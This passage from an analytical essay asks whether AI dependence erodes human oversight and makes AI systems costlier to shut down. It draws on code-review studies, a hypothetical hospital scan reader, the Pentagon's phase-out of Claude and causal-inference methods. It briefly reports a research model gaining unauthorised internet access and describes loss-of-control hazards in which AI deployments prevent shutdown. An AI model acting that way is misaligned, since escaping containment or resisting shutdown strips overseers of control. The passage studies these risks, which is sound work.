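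The full simulation had no such jump. High and low starting trust led to the same result at every strength of social proof, so there was no hysteresis. Biswas attributes this to differences between people, chance in a finite group, and the constantly shifting advantage of care. Biswas expects real overreliance to build up gradually, which would make it harder to notice.

Even the smooth collapse assumes that people are strongly influenced by what others do. A fully correct answer is worth 1 in the model, so at s = 0.6 the comfort of doing what everybody else does is worth more than half as much as a correct answer. At s = 0.3, it is about twice the penalty for checking a typical hard task. That explains why reducing that penalty raised the rate of checking only from 4% to 12% in the simulation. Making other people's checks visible raised it to 100%, but Biswas gave that influence a strength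 of 1.0, over three times the strength of the harmful influence. Nobody has measured either strength in a real workplace. A hospital could start by recording whether radiologists open fewer scans after seeing colleagues sign reports without looking.

### What overseeing does to the overseer

Dependence on AI can weaken oversight by depriving people of practice, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents makes this worse. Supervisors have to follow long streams of plans and actions while repeatedly approving the next step, so they tire and start to approve by habit. They also lose track of the situation because they watch the work instead of doing it, and over time they lose the expertise needed to step in.

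Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop. Developers may train models on overseers' approvals. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, this training will produce more such output, and the next round will be harder to scrutinise. This would strengthen the link from dependence to weaker oversight over time. They present this as a potential failure and report no actual cases.

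They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise while the work is under way. This makes agents harder to adapt to, but it doesn't show that adaptation will fail.

Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion that "oversight degrades the overseer" is broader than their evidence. Their position paper contains no new experiments, and much of the research it cites concerns people who use AI to write, learn or make decisions. Passively approving an AI's output probably does weaken the skills needed to oversee it. But a radiologist who reads each scan before seeing the AI report is also overseeing the system, and gets plenty of practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this order of work, along with regular unaided practice and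 planted errors to test whether overseers are paying attention. The degradation would then come from a particular way of organising oversight, which an employer can change.

### One company that doubled its output

The best field evidence on review time comes from a software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and the share the company labelled as written by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

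Review changed as follows:

| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Total output grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have done as much detailed checking as before while their workload grew, which fits the second route. There is little evidence that they had come to trust AI code, because AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than comparable changes by the same author in the same month.

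The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

Reverts are a poor measure of oversight, however, because developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem. If fewer people read the code, more problems may go unnoticed, and the revert rate could stay flat or fall while faults accumulate. He and colleagues point out that the measure also misses defects that developers repair in other ways, service failures, and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. It also doesn't show whether anyone at the company still understands the code. The equivalent in the hospital would be judging the AI system by how many reports radiologists retract.

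The study also provides weaker evidence about what caused the change in review than about AI's effect on output. He and colleagues estimated the effect on output by comparing developers before and after they started using AI. They could only describe the change in review, because it reached everyone at about the same time. Part of that change came from the company's decision to route some code changes through AI review and automatic approval. The study also measured use of AI rather than dependence on it, and a team that writes 90% of its code with AI might still be able to work without it.

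### Habit or better code?

Reviewers of open-source software show a pattern closer to misplaced trust. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents in 2025. They approved 27.9% of the pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects declined over the same months.

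Approvals may have risen because the agents improved. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, as they had no direct measure of code quality, but they favour habit as the explanation. They found that approval tracked a reviewer's experience rather than the date, but the two are hard to separate because each reviewer gains experience over time. They also found that the reviewers whose approvals rose most cut their comments most, as would be expected if they had found less to object to.

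Other studies of open-source projects also found that AI-written code often gets little independent human attention. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did occur. They used the same dataset as Yu and colleagues, so the two findings are not fully independent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made jointly by people and AI closed without an explicit review, and that contributors with no established role in the project got theirs approved especially fast.

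There is also evidence in the other direction. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. This is compatible with the evidence of weaker oversight if many AI-written changes get no review and the rest are reviewed carefully. An average over only the reviewed changes would then make oversight look stronger than it is.

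### AI as a reviewer

Dependence on AI might also strengthen oversight, because AI can do some of the checking. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end, close to the 89% that people had covered at the start. Automated reviewers can catch routine mistakes and leave people free to think about the design. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for this purpose when the property being checked needs no judgement. AI can also help fix the problems that reviewers find. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a system that turned up to 31% of reviewers' comments into working changes.

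Wider coverage does not guarantee good reviews, and He and colleagues note that evaluation of automated reviewers has only just begun. A reviewer built on the same model as the AI author may also miss the same errors. Even a good automated reviewer has a mixed effect on the proposed loop. It helps the institution notice errors while it is running, but it adds another AI system that the institution relies on, and it would disappear in the same outage as the system it checks. A hospital that uses a second AI system to check the first might have better oversight on an ordinary day, but shutting down its AI systems might be more disruptive.

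Other measures aim to protect the human part of oversight directly. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors choose a piece of AI research and ask the team responsible to explain it without AI help. If nobody on the team understands an important part, work on it stops until somebody does. They expect the prospect of an audit to have an effect by itself, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more. No frontier AI company is known to have adopted these audits, so their effect is untested.

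### The sign and strength of the link

Heavier reliance on AI probably weakens human oversight under the usual working arrangements, so this link in the loop is more likely to be destabilising than stabilising. The evidence is strongest for review time. The evidence that skills fade comes mostly from learners and short studies, and the evidence for misplaced trust is mixed.

No study provides an estimate of the link's strength that could go into the loop-gain formula. At the company with the doubled output, the share of changes with a written human comment fell by nearly half as AI came to write most of the code, but the number of comments per reviewer hardly changed. The link therefore looks fairly strong if oversight is defined as coverage, but almost absent if it is defined as what each reviewer can still do. The second definition is closer to oversight capacity in the proposed cascade,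 because a company could recover by producing less if its reviewers were only overloaded, but not if they no longer understood the code.

Neither model provides evidence of a threshold in this link. The two stable states in *The enrichment paradox* follow from the form of its equations, and the tipping point in the simplified theory of overreliance disappeared in the fuller simulation. The field studies show steady drifts over months, which could also occur without a tipping point.

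## From weaker oversight to costlier shutdown, and back to dependence

Weaker oversight could make a shutdown more disruptive in two ways. People who can't tell which part of a system is faulty have to switch off more of it, and an organisation that has lost its experts has fewer people to do the work by hand while it is off. Growing dependence also makes a shutdown more disruptive directly, because more work stops when the system stops. The proposed loop requires the two effects of weaker oversight. If dependence makes a shutdown more disruptive only directly, oversight may still decline, but its decline doesn't affect the other variables.

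### One fault, four shutdowns

Suppose the hypothetical hospital's AI system reads 400 scans a day and begins to miss fractures on images from one new scanner, which produces 40 of them. If the radiologists trace the fault, they can stop the system for those 40 scans and leave it running for the rest. If they can't, the hospital has to stop it for all 400. The number of scans that go unread each day also depends on how many the staff can read themselves:

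| | Staff can read 60 a day | Staff can read 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fault traced to the scanner | 0 | 20 |
| Fault not traced | 340 | 380 |

Tracing the fault makes by far the larger difference. It also shortens the disruption, because the hospital can't safely restart the system until someone finds the cause.

The difference between the columns shows a risk of double counting. Without the AI system, 340 scans a day would go unread with the larger staff and 380 with the smaller one, so losing people who could run the fallback is, by definition, already a rise in dependence. An analyst who also counted that rise as an effect of weaker oversight would count it twice. The ability to trace a fault gives a cleaner test of this link, because it changes the cost of a shutdown without changing what would happen if the system were withdrawn completely.

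Staff can sometimes find a fault without understanding it. If the system has eight modules that they can stop separately, they could stop four, run test scans with known answers through the others, and see whether the errors persist. Three rounds of halving would identify the faulty module. This takes little expertise, but it requires trustworthy test scans and modules that can be stopped separately. A hospital with both might have weak oversight and still face only modest disruption from a shutdown.

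Poor oversight also lets errors run longer before anybody notices. If the hospital knows the fault began three weeks ago on one scanner, it has 840 old reports to recheck. If it knows neither the scanner nor the date, it might have to recheck two years of reports, or about 292,000. The hospital would have to do this rechecking even if it left the system on, but the work would fall to the same radiologists who are needed for the fallback.

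### What people need in order to intervene

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides the ability to intervene in an AI-driven process into six components. Applied to the hospital, they cover more than oversight:

| Component | Question for the hospital | Place in the proposed chain |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Which module or scanner produces the errors? | Oversight capacity |
| Observability | Would anyone see the errors? | Oversight capacity |
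| Authority | Who may stop the system at night? | Oversight capacity, in part |
| Isolation | Can staff stop one module alone? | None: it depends on the system's design |
| Dependence | What essential work would stop too? | Dependence |
| Independent fallback | Who or what could read the scans instead? | Dependence |

The paper gives no formula for combining the components and doesn't claim that one causes another. It lists dependence and localisation side by side, which is at least as consistent with a direct effect on shutdown cost as with an effect through oversight.

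It adds that a fallback has to be independent of the failure it covers. A second scan reader built on the same model would not meet this requirement. It also notes that people can act before they understand a problem, since a warning alone can trigger automatic limits and precautionary shutdowns. That saves time, but a hospital that acts before it has a diagnosis faces the consequences in the bottom row of the first table.

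Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, turn similar concerns into design requirements. They analysed a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents, that lets an AI coding agent work on its own software. One of their eight hazards is a deployment whose dependencies prevent a safe shutdown or rollback, meaning a return to an earlier working version. They set three requirements:

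- The company must not create such dependencies at any point.
- If it discovers one, it must restore the ability to roll back and shut down before the agent takes any more safety-relevant actions.
- If the dependency has already caused losses, the company must stop the agent by other means, such as cutting its network access or revoking its credentials, and redesign the deployment before using it again.

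Under these rules, the hospital would add no new uses of the scan reader until staff had rehearsed a day without it. A company that followed them could not keep building work around a system it was unable to remove. But if the company applies the rules late, it has to halt the agent when halting it has already become unsafe, so they work only if somebody spots the dependency early.

Oversight matters more directly in another hazard that Carlucci and colleagues describe, in which the company accepts AI-written code without an effective independent check. If such code spreads and does harm, they require the company to find every affected item and everything that later used it, including live services and automated builds. People have more to trace if they checked less at the start. Stopping the agent doesn't remove its code, and the agent's earlier work gradually becomes part of the tests and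 documentation people use to judge later work.

Carlucci and colleagues also noticed that AI companies' public frameworks name an executive who may expand deployment before a full audit, but nobody who may pause or restrict it. The companies may well have such a person without saying so publicly. Carlucci and colleagues also derived the hazards from a reconstruction, and had no operational data to show whether any of them occurs in practice.

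### When dependence alone is enough

The best-known argument that AI will become too costly to switch off hardly depends on oversight weakening. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect AI-run operations to move too fast for people to match. Firms then need more AI to keep up, and those that hold back lose to competitors. In time, essential infrastructure and markets become so entangled with AI that removing it would risk collapse, and the cost of pressing the off switch becomes "more and more prohibitive". They make a similar argument about armies, which would be outmatched without AI.

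This loop differs in shape from the proposed cascade. Dependence leads to more dependence through competition and speed, and the high shutdown cost is a result. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that people lose the skills needed to take back control, but their argument would work without that step. They offer no data on how fast any of this happens.

Their comparison of AI to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense disruption, also suggests a limit to the argument. That is true of a whole national grid, but engineers routinely isolate a failed line, find out why it failed and reconnect it. People can have good control over a system that is too disruptive to shut down entirely, provided that they understand it well enough to switch off parts of it.

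The route from dependence to shutdown cost matters because it determines which remedy works. In the linear loop from the earlier example, suppose each unit of dependence adds 0.6 units of shutdown cost directly and 0.15 through weaker oversight, and each unit of shutdown cost adds 0.8 units of dependence. The total loop gain is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so an initial increase in dependence grows to 2.5 times its size. If the hospital fully protected its oversight, the increase would still grow to 1.9 times its size. If the 0.6 and the 0.15 were swapped, the same protection would reduce the growth from 2.5 times to 1.14.

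All these numbers are invented, but the contrast holds more widely. If only the direct route from dependence to shutdown cost exists, the loop has only those two variables, and weaker oversight is a side effect. Training radiologists to trace faults might then still help patients, but it would not slow the growth of dependence.

### What removal has cost so far

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarised it as a warning that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the report's foreword, by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the years and billions describe telecoms equipment made by Huawei and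 ZTE, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. The estimate in years is therefore an analogy with that equipment. For AI models, the foreword says that replacement "can take months of work" and that tracing copies and adaptations is far harder than finding a piece of equipment.

According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the food delivery company DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, though it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. DoorDash had approved 25 families of Chinese models and knew what it was running, so poor oversight doesn't explain the six months. The delay seems to depend on how deeply the model is embedded in the system, which suggests that dependence can make shutdown harder directly, without weakening oversight first.

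A case involving the coding company Anysphere is closer to the problem of tracing a fault. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but this became public only when an independent developer identified the base model. A customer who had to remove every Chinese model might not have known to check Composer 2. However, the customer lacked information from the supplier, and skilled staff might not have made up for that. The committee chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would provide this information.

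The largest documented case is the Pentagon's removal of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. At the end of February 2026, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had six months to phase them out. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised for classified settings, and that the military was still using it in the war with Iran a week after the order.

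Predictions of how hard it would be for the Pentagon to replace Claude depended on which tasks people counted. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, swapping one model for another would take minutes, but retraining the people who relied on it would take much longer. Unnamed sources in *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* predicted at least three months without an equally powerful tool on classified networks, since operators would have to reconfigure data feeds and check that the replacements worked as expected. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported that Palantir, a data company whose Maven-related contracts have a potential value of over $1 billion, would also have to rebuild parts of Maven, its military intelligence software.

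By June, the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, officials told Vincent that they expected to finish moving classified work by October (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), published by the Korean site iNews24, cited the BBC in reporting that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October. The department had planned to finish by the end of August but ran late because Claude was part of several systems.

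The removal therefore took about seven months, and the reported cause of the delay again fits the direct route. None of these reports suggests that weak oversight contributed. It could have, because staff who no longer knew what good intelligence analysis looked like would have struggled to check a replacement. The Pentagon also replaced one AI model with others, so seven months is the time it took to change suppliers. Returning the same work to people would probably have taken longer.

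Outages resemble a complete withdrawal more closely, but only its first few hours. When ChatGPT was unreliable for much of a working day in June 2025, users who expected it back soon could postpone their work, but a hospital could not postpone its scans for six months. Users also don't have to decide what to switch off during an outage, so it can reveal the direct effect of dependence but provides little evidence of whether they could trace a fault.

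### A pause in training

OpenAI has shown that a leading AI company can halt its most advanced work. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

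These are real improvements in the ability to isolate a system, but they provide little information about shutdown cost. A model in training has no customers, and no hospital has planned its night shift around it. If the company stops training, it loses time, leaves expensive computers idle and may fall behind its rivals, but it can save its work and resume later. The hospital could probably stop its scan reader within 35 seconds too, but the disruption would come afterwards, as unread scans piled up.

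A better test inside an AI company would be to take the coding agents away from its engineers for the same eleven days. The engineers rely on AI for most of their code, so the company would learn how much of its work could continue and whether anyone could repair the existing software without AI.

### From a costly shutdown back to dependence

The chain is a loop only if costlier shutdown leaves dependence higher than it would otherwise have been. Managers will keep a system they find too costly to remove, but this explains only why dependence doesn't fall.

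An organisation that keeps adding AI systems can become more dependent on AI just by retiring fewer old ones. Suppose a group of hospitals adopts five new uses of AI each year and drops a fifth of its existing ones. The number in use settles at 25. If high shutdown costs cut the share dropped to a tenth, the number settles at 50. If adoption stops, the number still falls, but more slowly than it would if the hospitals dropped a fifth each year.

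The effect becomes much stronger if each additional use makes the others harder to drop. Suppose the share of uses dropped each year is 20%/(1 + N/50), where N is the number of uses, so the share is close to 20% when there are few uses and falls as N rises. With five adoptions a year, N settles at 50. With eight, it settles at 200, compared with 40 if the share had stayed at 20%. With ten or more, it grows until there is nothing left to hand over. Returning to eight adoptions a year would reverse the growth, but a group that had reached 500 uses would at first lose only about one a year. This invented rule produces severe lock-in without a second stable state, so a hospital could become practically unable to reverse course without having crossed a threshold like the ball's.

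The Pentagon case contains some evidence of postponement. The military kept using Claude in wartime after the order to stop. According to the blog Live in the Future, a Pentagon memo of 11 March also allowed possible exemptions for mission-critical systems. Such exemptions would preserve the uses that are hardest to remove, and other work could then be built around them. But the difficulty of removing Claude only delayed the exit, which the Pentagon completed in October, just weeks behind schedule.

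The Huawei case is no better evidence for the link. A House committee warned about the company's equipment in 2012, but some carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it. The House Homeland Security Committee says they did so because it was affordable and worked, so the difficulty of leaving was not the reason. When removing the equipment later proved expensive, Congress paid for it. In both cases, people eventually responded to a costly dependence by ending it.

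Neither case tests dependence on AI as a whole, though. The Pentagon's work moved from one AI company to others, and 정 reports that military use of OpenAI's tools had recently grown. Managers might still build more work around AI because doing without it entirely would be very hard, even while they change suppliers freely.

Suppliers and their allies could also deliberately strengthen the return link. The House report quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy describing a strategy of cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This strategy would work less well for open-weight models, which customers can download and run on their own computers. IANS points out that a customer can keep using such a model even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions.

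In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička suggests that the people who would lose most from an AI shutdown could organise politically to prevent one. Workers, service firms and infrastructure providers whose livelihoods depend on AI might join its owners in an "AI-loyalist" bloc that defends the system and makes further dependence seem normal. Jedlička considers this plausible but does not claim to have observed it.

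Carlucci and colleagues list smaller versions of the same problem inside a company. An engineer who knows that a system should stop may delay because stopping it would hurt them personally. A shutdown that proves unnecessary can also make colleagues less willing to order or obey the next one. A language model helped generate these scenarios, and they are hypotheses to investigate. They could explain why a company delays a shutdown, but by themselves they don't show that it would hand over more work to AI.

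### Resistance to the loop

Jedlička also objects to the whole genre, arguing that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of the early revolts was often short-lived. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which would make a single worldwide slide less likely.

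The objection is slightly too strong, since Kulveit and colleagues ask whether the economy, culture and the state could restrain one another. But it applies fully to the three-link loop, which has no restraining link. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also accepts that responses can dampen a disruption, and that researchers have to establish the direction and strength of feedback for each system.

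Recent events partly support Jedlička. OpenAI responded to its incident with a pause and then tighter containment, and its frontier training now runs without live internet access. This strengthened oversight but did not reduce anyone's dependence on AI.

The dispute over Claude is a clearer case. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the Pentagon refused to let a supplier restrict "the lawful use of a critical capability". Its dependence on one company had become a reason to leave it. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals and investors were suddenly calling small defence AI companies. Having more suppliers makes it easier to leave any one of them. It may also make managers more comfortable relying on AI in general, and it doesn't protect against a fault that all the models share.

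Regulation could also restrain the loop. The House committee chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but they also call for building American models for companies to use instead, so the main effect would again be a change of supplier. The bill of materials might do more, because it would help any organisation find out which of its systems a faulty model affects.

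These responses make it easier to stop, trace or replace a particular AI system, which weakens the effect of dependence on shutdown cost. None of them clearly reduces dependence on AI itself, but weakening this one link could be enough to keep the loop gain below 1 even while dependence continues to rise.

The best reply to Jedlička is that restraint relies on abilities that the loop erodes, as in a disempowerment spiral. With a reinforcing gain of 0.8 and a restraining gain of 0.5, the loop amplifies an initial increase in dependence about 1.4 times. If the restraining gain falls to 0.1, the loop amplifies the same increase 3.3 times, even though the reinforcing gain is unchanged. A model that holds restraint constant would not include this effect.

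Restraint also needs a trigger. For OpenAI it was a model that reached the internet, for the Pentagon a public dispute with its supplier, and for the House committees concern about a foreign rival. A hospital whose AI reads scans well has no such trigger.

Outsiders can make up for some of this, because the loop inside one organisation doesn't erode their skills. The White House, not the analysts who used Claude, gave the order to drop it, and an independent developer exposed the Chinese model inside Anysphere's product. The reply to Jedlička is therefore strongest if the outsiders' skills have eroded too, for example if every hospital in a region has stopped training radiologists and the regulator relies on the suppliers' own tests.

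## Whether the coupling can be measured

Suppose an analyst measures the three variables in a group of hospitals. Since the start, dependence has risen by 2.05 units, the loss of oversight by 1.64 and shutdown cost by 1.31. In the linear loop from the earlier example, with the first two links at 0.8, two different histories produce exactly these figures:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
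| Outside push on dependence | 2.05 | 1 |
| Link from shutdown cost to dependence | 0 | 0.8 |
| Loop gain | 0 | 0.512 |
| Final rise in dependence | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Final loss of oversight | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Final rise in shutdown cost | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Share of a brief extra rise in dependence left after 3 time units | 5% | 18% |
| Share left after 5 time units | 1% | 12% |

The managers need to know whether there is feedback in their case. If there is, cutting the link from oversight to shutdown cost would lower dependence from 2.05 to 1. Otherwise, dependence would stay at 2.05.

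A quantity in a model is identifiable if the available data could determine its value. The loop gain is not identifiable from the three levels, even with perfect measurements, but it is identifiable from the response to a shock. Suppose a supplier's free trial briefly raises dependence and then ends. Without feedback, the extra dependence fades at a rate of 1. If there is feedback, the increase has already affected oversight and shutdown cost, which in turn affect dependence, so the slowest part fades at a rate of only 0.2.

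Slow recovery can have other causes, though. If contracts run for five years, dependence might fade slowly even without a loop. To test this, the analyst could break the loop, for example by lending the hospitals outside reviewers so that oversight stays constant. Dependence would then fade faster if the loop had been slowing the recovery, and at the same speed if the contracts had.

*The enrichment paradox* runs into the same difficulty with national test scores. Four different curves each explain between 82% and 92% of the variation in the same seven averages, but they give different predictions about whether skills would recover if people gave up the technology. The single series could not determine the model's learning rate even to within a factor of a thousand, although a panel of 15 countries narrowed the range considerably.

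### Why ordinary data mislead

Rising AI capability could make dependence appear to weaken oversight when it does not. Better models attract more work, and their output may be harder to check. Suppose each unit of capability raises dependence by 1 unit and directly weakens oversight by 0.5, while dependence itself has no effect on oversight. An analyst who plots lost oversight against dependence will find a straight line with a slope of 0.5. If each unit of dependence actually improved oversight by 0.2, the slope would still be positive, at 0.3, and the analyst could wrongly conclude that dependence weakens oversight.

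Adjusting for capability would help only if analysts could measure it, and capability has no agreed scale. They would also need hospitals whose dependence differs for reasons unrelated to capability, such as the date an old contract expired.

Causation may also run the other way. A hospital with weak oversight might buy more AI because its staff can't cope without it. If each unit of lost oversight raises dependence by 0.5, dependence has no effect on oversight, and both variables receive independent shocks of equal size, a regression of lost oversight on dependence still gives a slope of 0.4.

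In 1993 the economist Charles Manski described a related difficulty, which he called the reflection problem. People in a group may behave alike because they influence one another, because they were similar to begin with, or because they face the same conditions, and the group's average behaviour is not enough to tell which. Suppose radiologists in one department accept 80% of AI reports unchecked. Each might be inclined to accept 80% regardless of colleagues, or each might be inclined to accept 40% and add half of the department's average, which also settles at 80%. Influence between colleagues made checking collapse in Biswas's simulation, so the two cases would need different remedies.

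Time series on AI are short, and most trend upwards. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a yearly series starting then has only a handful of points, and any two steadily rising series will look closely related. Removing the trends also removes most of the information. Estimating a recovery rate requires an even longer series. Readings one time unit apart have a correlation of 0.37 if the variable recovers at a rate of 1, and 0.82 if it recovers at a rate of 0.2. With 12 readings, an estimate near 0.37 has a standard error of about 0.27, which is too large to distinguish the two rates with confidence. Forty readings would reduce the error to 0.15, but collecting them quarterly would take ten years.

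The meaning of the measures would probably change over ten years. For example, ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports nearly 315,000 user complaints about disruptions to Claude in the first quarter of 2026, after almost none in early 2025. The rise reflects growth in the number of users as well as technical faults, so the count is a poor measure of reliability.

Surveys may also measure something other than what their labels suggest. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a survey of software engineers, measures dependence partly by how often the engineers think about AI tools or use them to reduce restlessness. These questions would miss the dependence of a hospital that could not function without its AI scan reader but whose staff never think about it. A separate question, which asks the engineers to imagine a day at work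 without the tools, comes closer to measuring whether essential work depends on AI.

The survey's questions on overreliance include whether engineers would be comfortable using AI code in live systems without human review. If an analyst added the answer to a dependence score, the score would predict weak oversight because it already includes an attitude to oversight.

Even good data from before a collapse may miss most of a link's effect. In the earlier one-way example, only about a fifth of the first element's influence on the second shows before the first one tips. To extrapolate the rest, an analyst would have to know how far the first element will move and that the link will keep the same form. If the link acts only during the transition, data from before it will not show the link at all.

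### The best case from climate science

Climate researchers have used observations to measure one disputed link, from the Atlantic circulation to the Amazon. The 2024 review of tipping interactions had listed its sign as unclear. Högner, Di Capua and colleagues (2025) studied monthly data from 1982 to 2022 in *Causal pathway from AMOC to Southern Amazon rainforest indicates stabilising interaction*.

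The researchers used four time series. Sea surface temperature in the subpolar North Atlantic, relative to the global average, served as a proxy for the strength of the circulation. The other three were the speed of a low-level wind over the Caribbean, rainfall in the southern Amazon, and the greenness of the forest measured by satellite. The researchers removed the trend and the seasonal cycle from each series and focused on the dry season, from May to September, when the forest has the least water.

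The method, an algorithm called PCMCI+, first treats every series, at delays of up to five months, as a possible cause of every other. For each series, it drops candidates that show no correlation with it, and then those whose correlation disappears once the algorithm accounts for stronger candidates. It then retests each remaining pair while holding the likely causes of both constant. A regression gives the strength of the links that pass this test.

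A surviving link counts as causal only under certain assumptions:

- The data include every factor that drives two or more of the series.
- Causes precede their effects, and the readings are frequent enough to show the order.
- The causal structure stays the same throughout the period.
- Two series are statistically independent exactly when the causal structure implies that they should be.

The statistical test in the main analysis also assumes that effects are linear.

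Högner and colleagues found that a weaker circulation brings more dry-season rain to the southern Amazon, partly through the Caribbean wind. Each sverdrup of weakening (a million cubic metres of water per second) adds 3.6 mm of rain a month, or 4.8%. They estimate that this has offset about 17% of the drying that would otherwise have happened since 1982. The link is therefore stabilising, at least in this region and season.

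The sign is the most secure part of the result. It was the same with five records of sea temperature, and it held in 500 repetitions that each left out five random years. But a variant of the independence test that first reshapes each series towards a normal distribution detected no link from the Atlantic. When Högner and colleagues extended the data back to 1940 and analysed 40-year windows separately, the algorithm detected the links only in the later windows. They suggest that better satellite-era data or a change in air pollution may explain this. The second explanation would mean that the strength of the link itself had changed.

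They also left out deforestation, which reduces rainfall in the region. Because they removed the trends, steady forest loss is unlikely to have created the link, though irregular bursts of clearing might have affected the estimate. Another reason I trust the 17% figure less than the sign is that it applies an effect found in fluctuations over two to four months to a decline that lasted four decades.

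The method would have much less evidence to draw on for AI. Högner's team had about 200 dry-season months and a plausible physical route from ocean to forest, whereas AI has been in wide use for only about four years. The assumptions would also be harder to defend, because capability is a common driver with no agreed measure, and each new generation of models may change the causal structure. The change from "unclear" to "stabilising" is also a reason not to assume the sign of a link in AI before measuring it.

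### Outages as accidental experiments

AI outages can show what people can do unaided, because nobody chooses when they happen. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) used outages this way in a study of 5,172 customer support agents at a large software firm. An AI system suggested replies during customers' chats, and the agents could use, edit or ignore them. Some outages affected agents who logged in after a crash but not colleagues who were already signed in, which split the agents almost at random.

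During outages, the agents finished chats 15% to 25% faster than they had before they got the system. If relying on the suggestions had eroded their skills, they should have done worse. The gain was small when the outage came a month after adoption and larger after three months. Agents who had followed the suggestions closely improved the most, while those who had often ignored them showed no gain.

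This is evidence about the first link, from dependence to weaker oversight, and it points the opposite way from the proposed cascade. However, the gain during outages was larger than the 10% to 15% gain when the system was working, which is odd if the AI was helping. Perhaps the chats during outages were easier, or the estimate is imprecise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They also had no data on whether these chats solved the customer's problem. More importantly, the agents still handled every conversation themselves, like a radiologist who reads each scan with an AI report alongside, so we can infer little from the result about a radiologist who has stopped reading scans.

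Other outage studies measure how much people use AI. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes research by Cheng Qiang, Lin Pengkai and Zhao Yue on eight ChatGPT outages during American trading hours in 2023. Trading volume fell by about 10% relative to its average, but only after about 30 minutes, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* found that small investors traded 5.6% less during outages, with no significant effect in a placebo test.

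These studies provide evidence about the direct effect of dependence on shutdown cost over a few hours. A fall in trading is not the same as a loss, since investors can often trade later. Outages are also not always random. According to ICTbusiness, disruptions to Claude cluster around surges in demand and the release of new models. People may be attempting unusual work on those days, so comparing outage days with ordinary days could mislead.

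### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and access returned four weeks later. The ban was a longer shock than any outage, and other European countries offered a comparison. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, and Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, both used it to study programmers on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They reached different conclusions:

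| | *Beyond Code* | *Heterogeneous Productivity Effects* |
|---|---|---|
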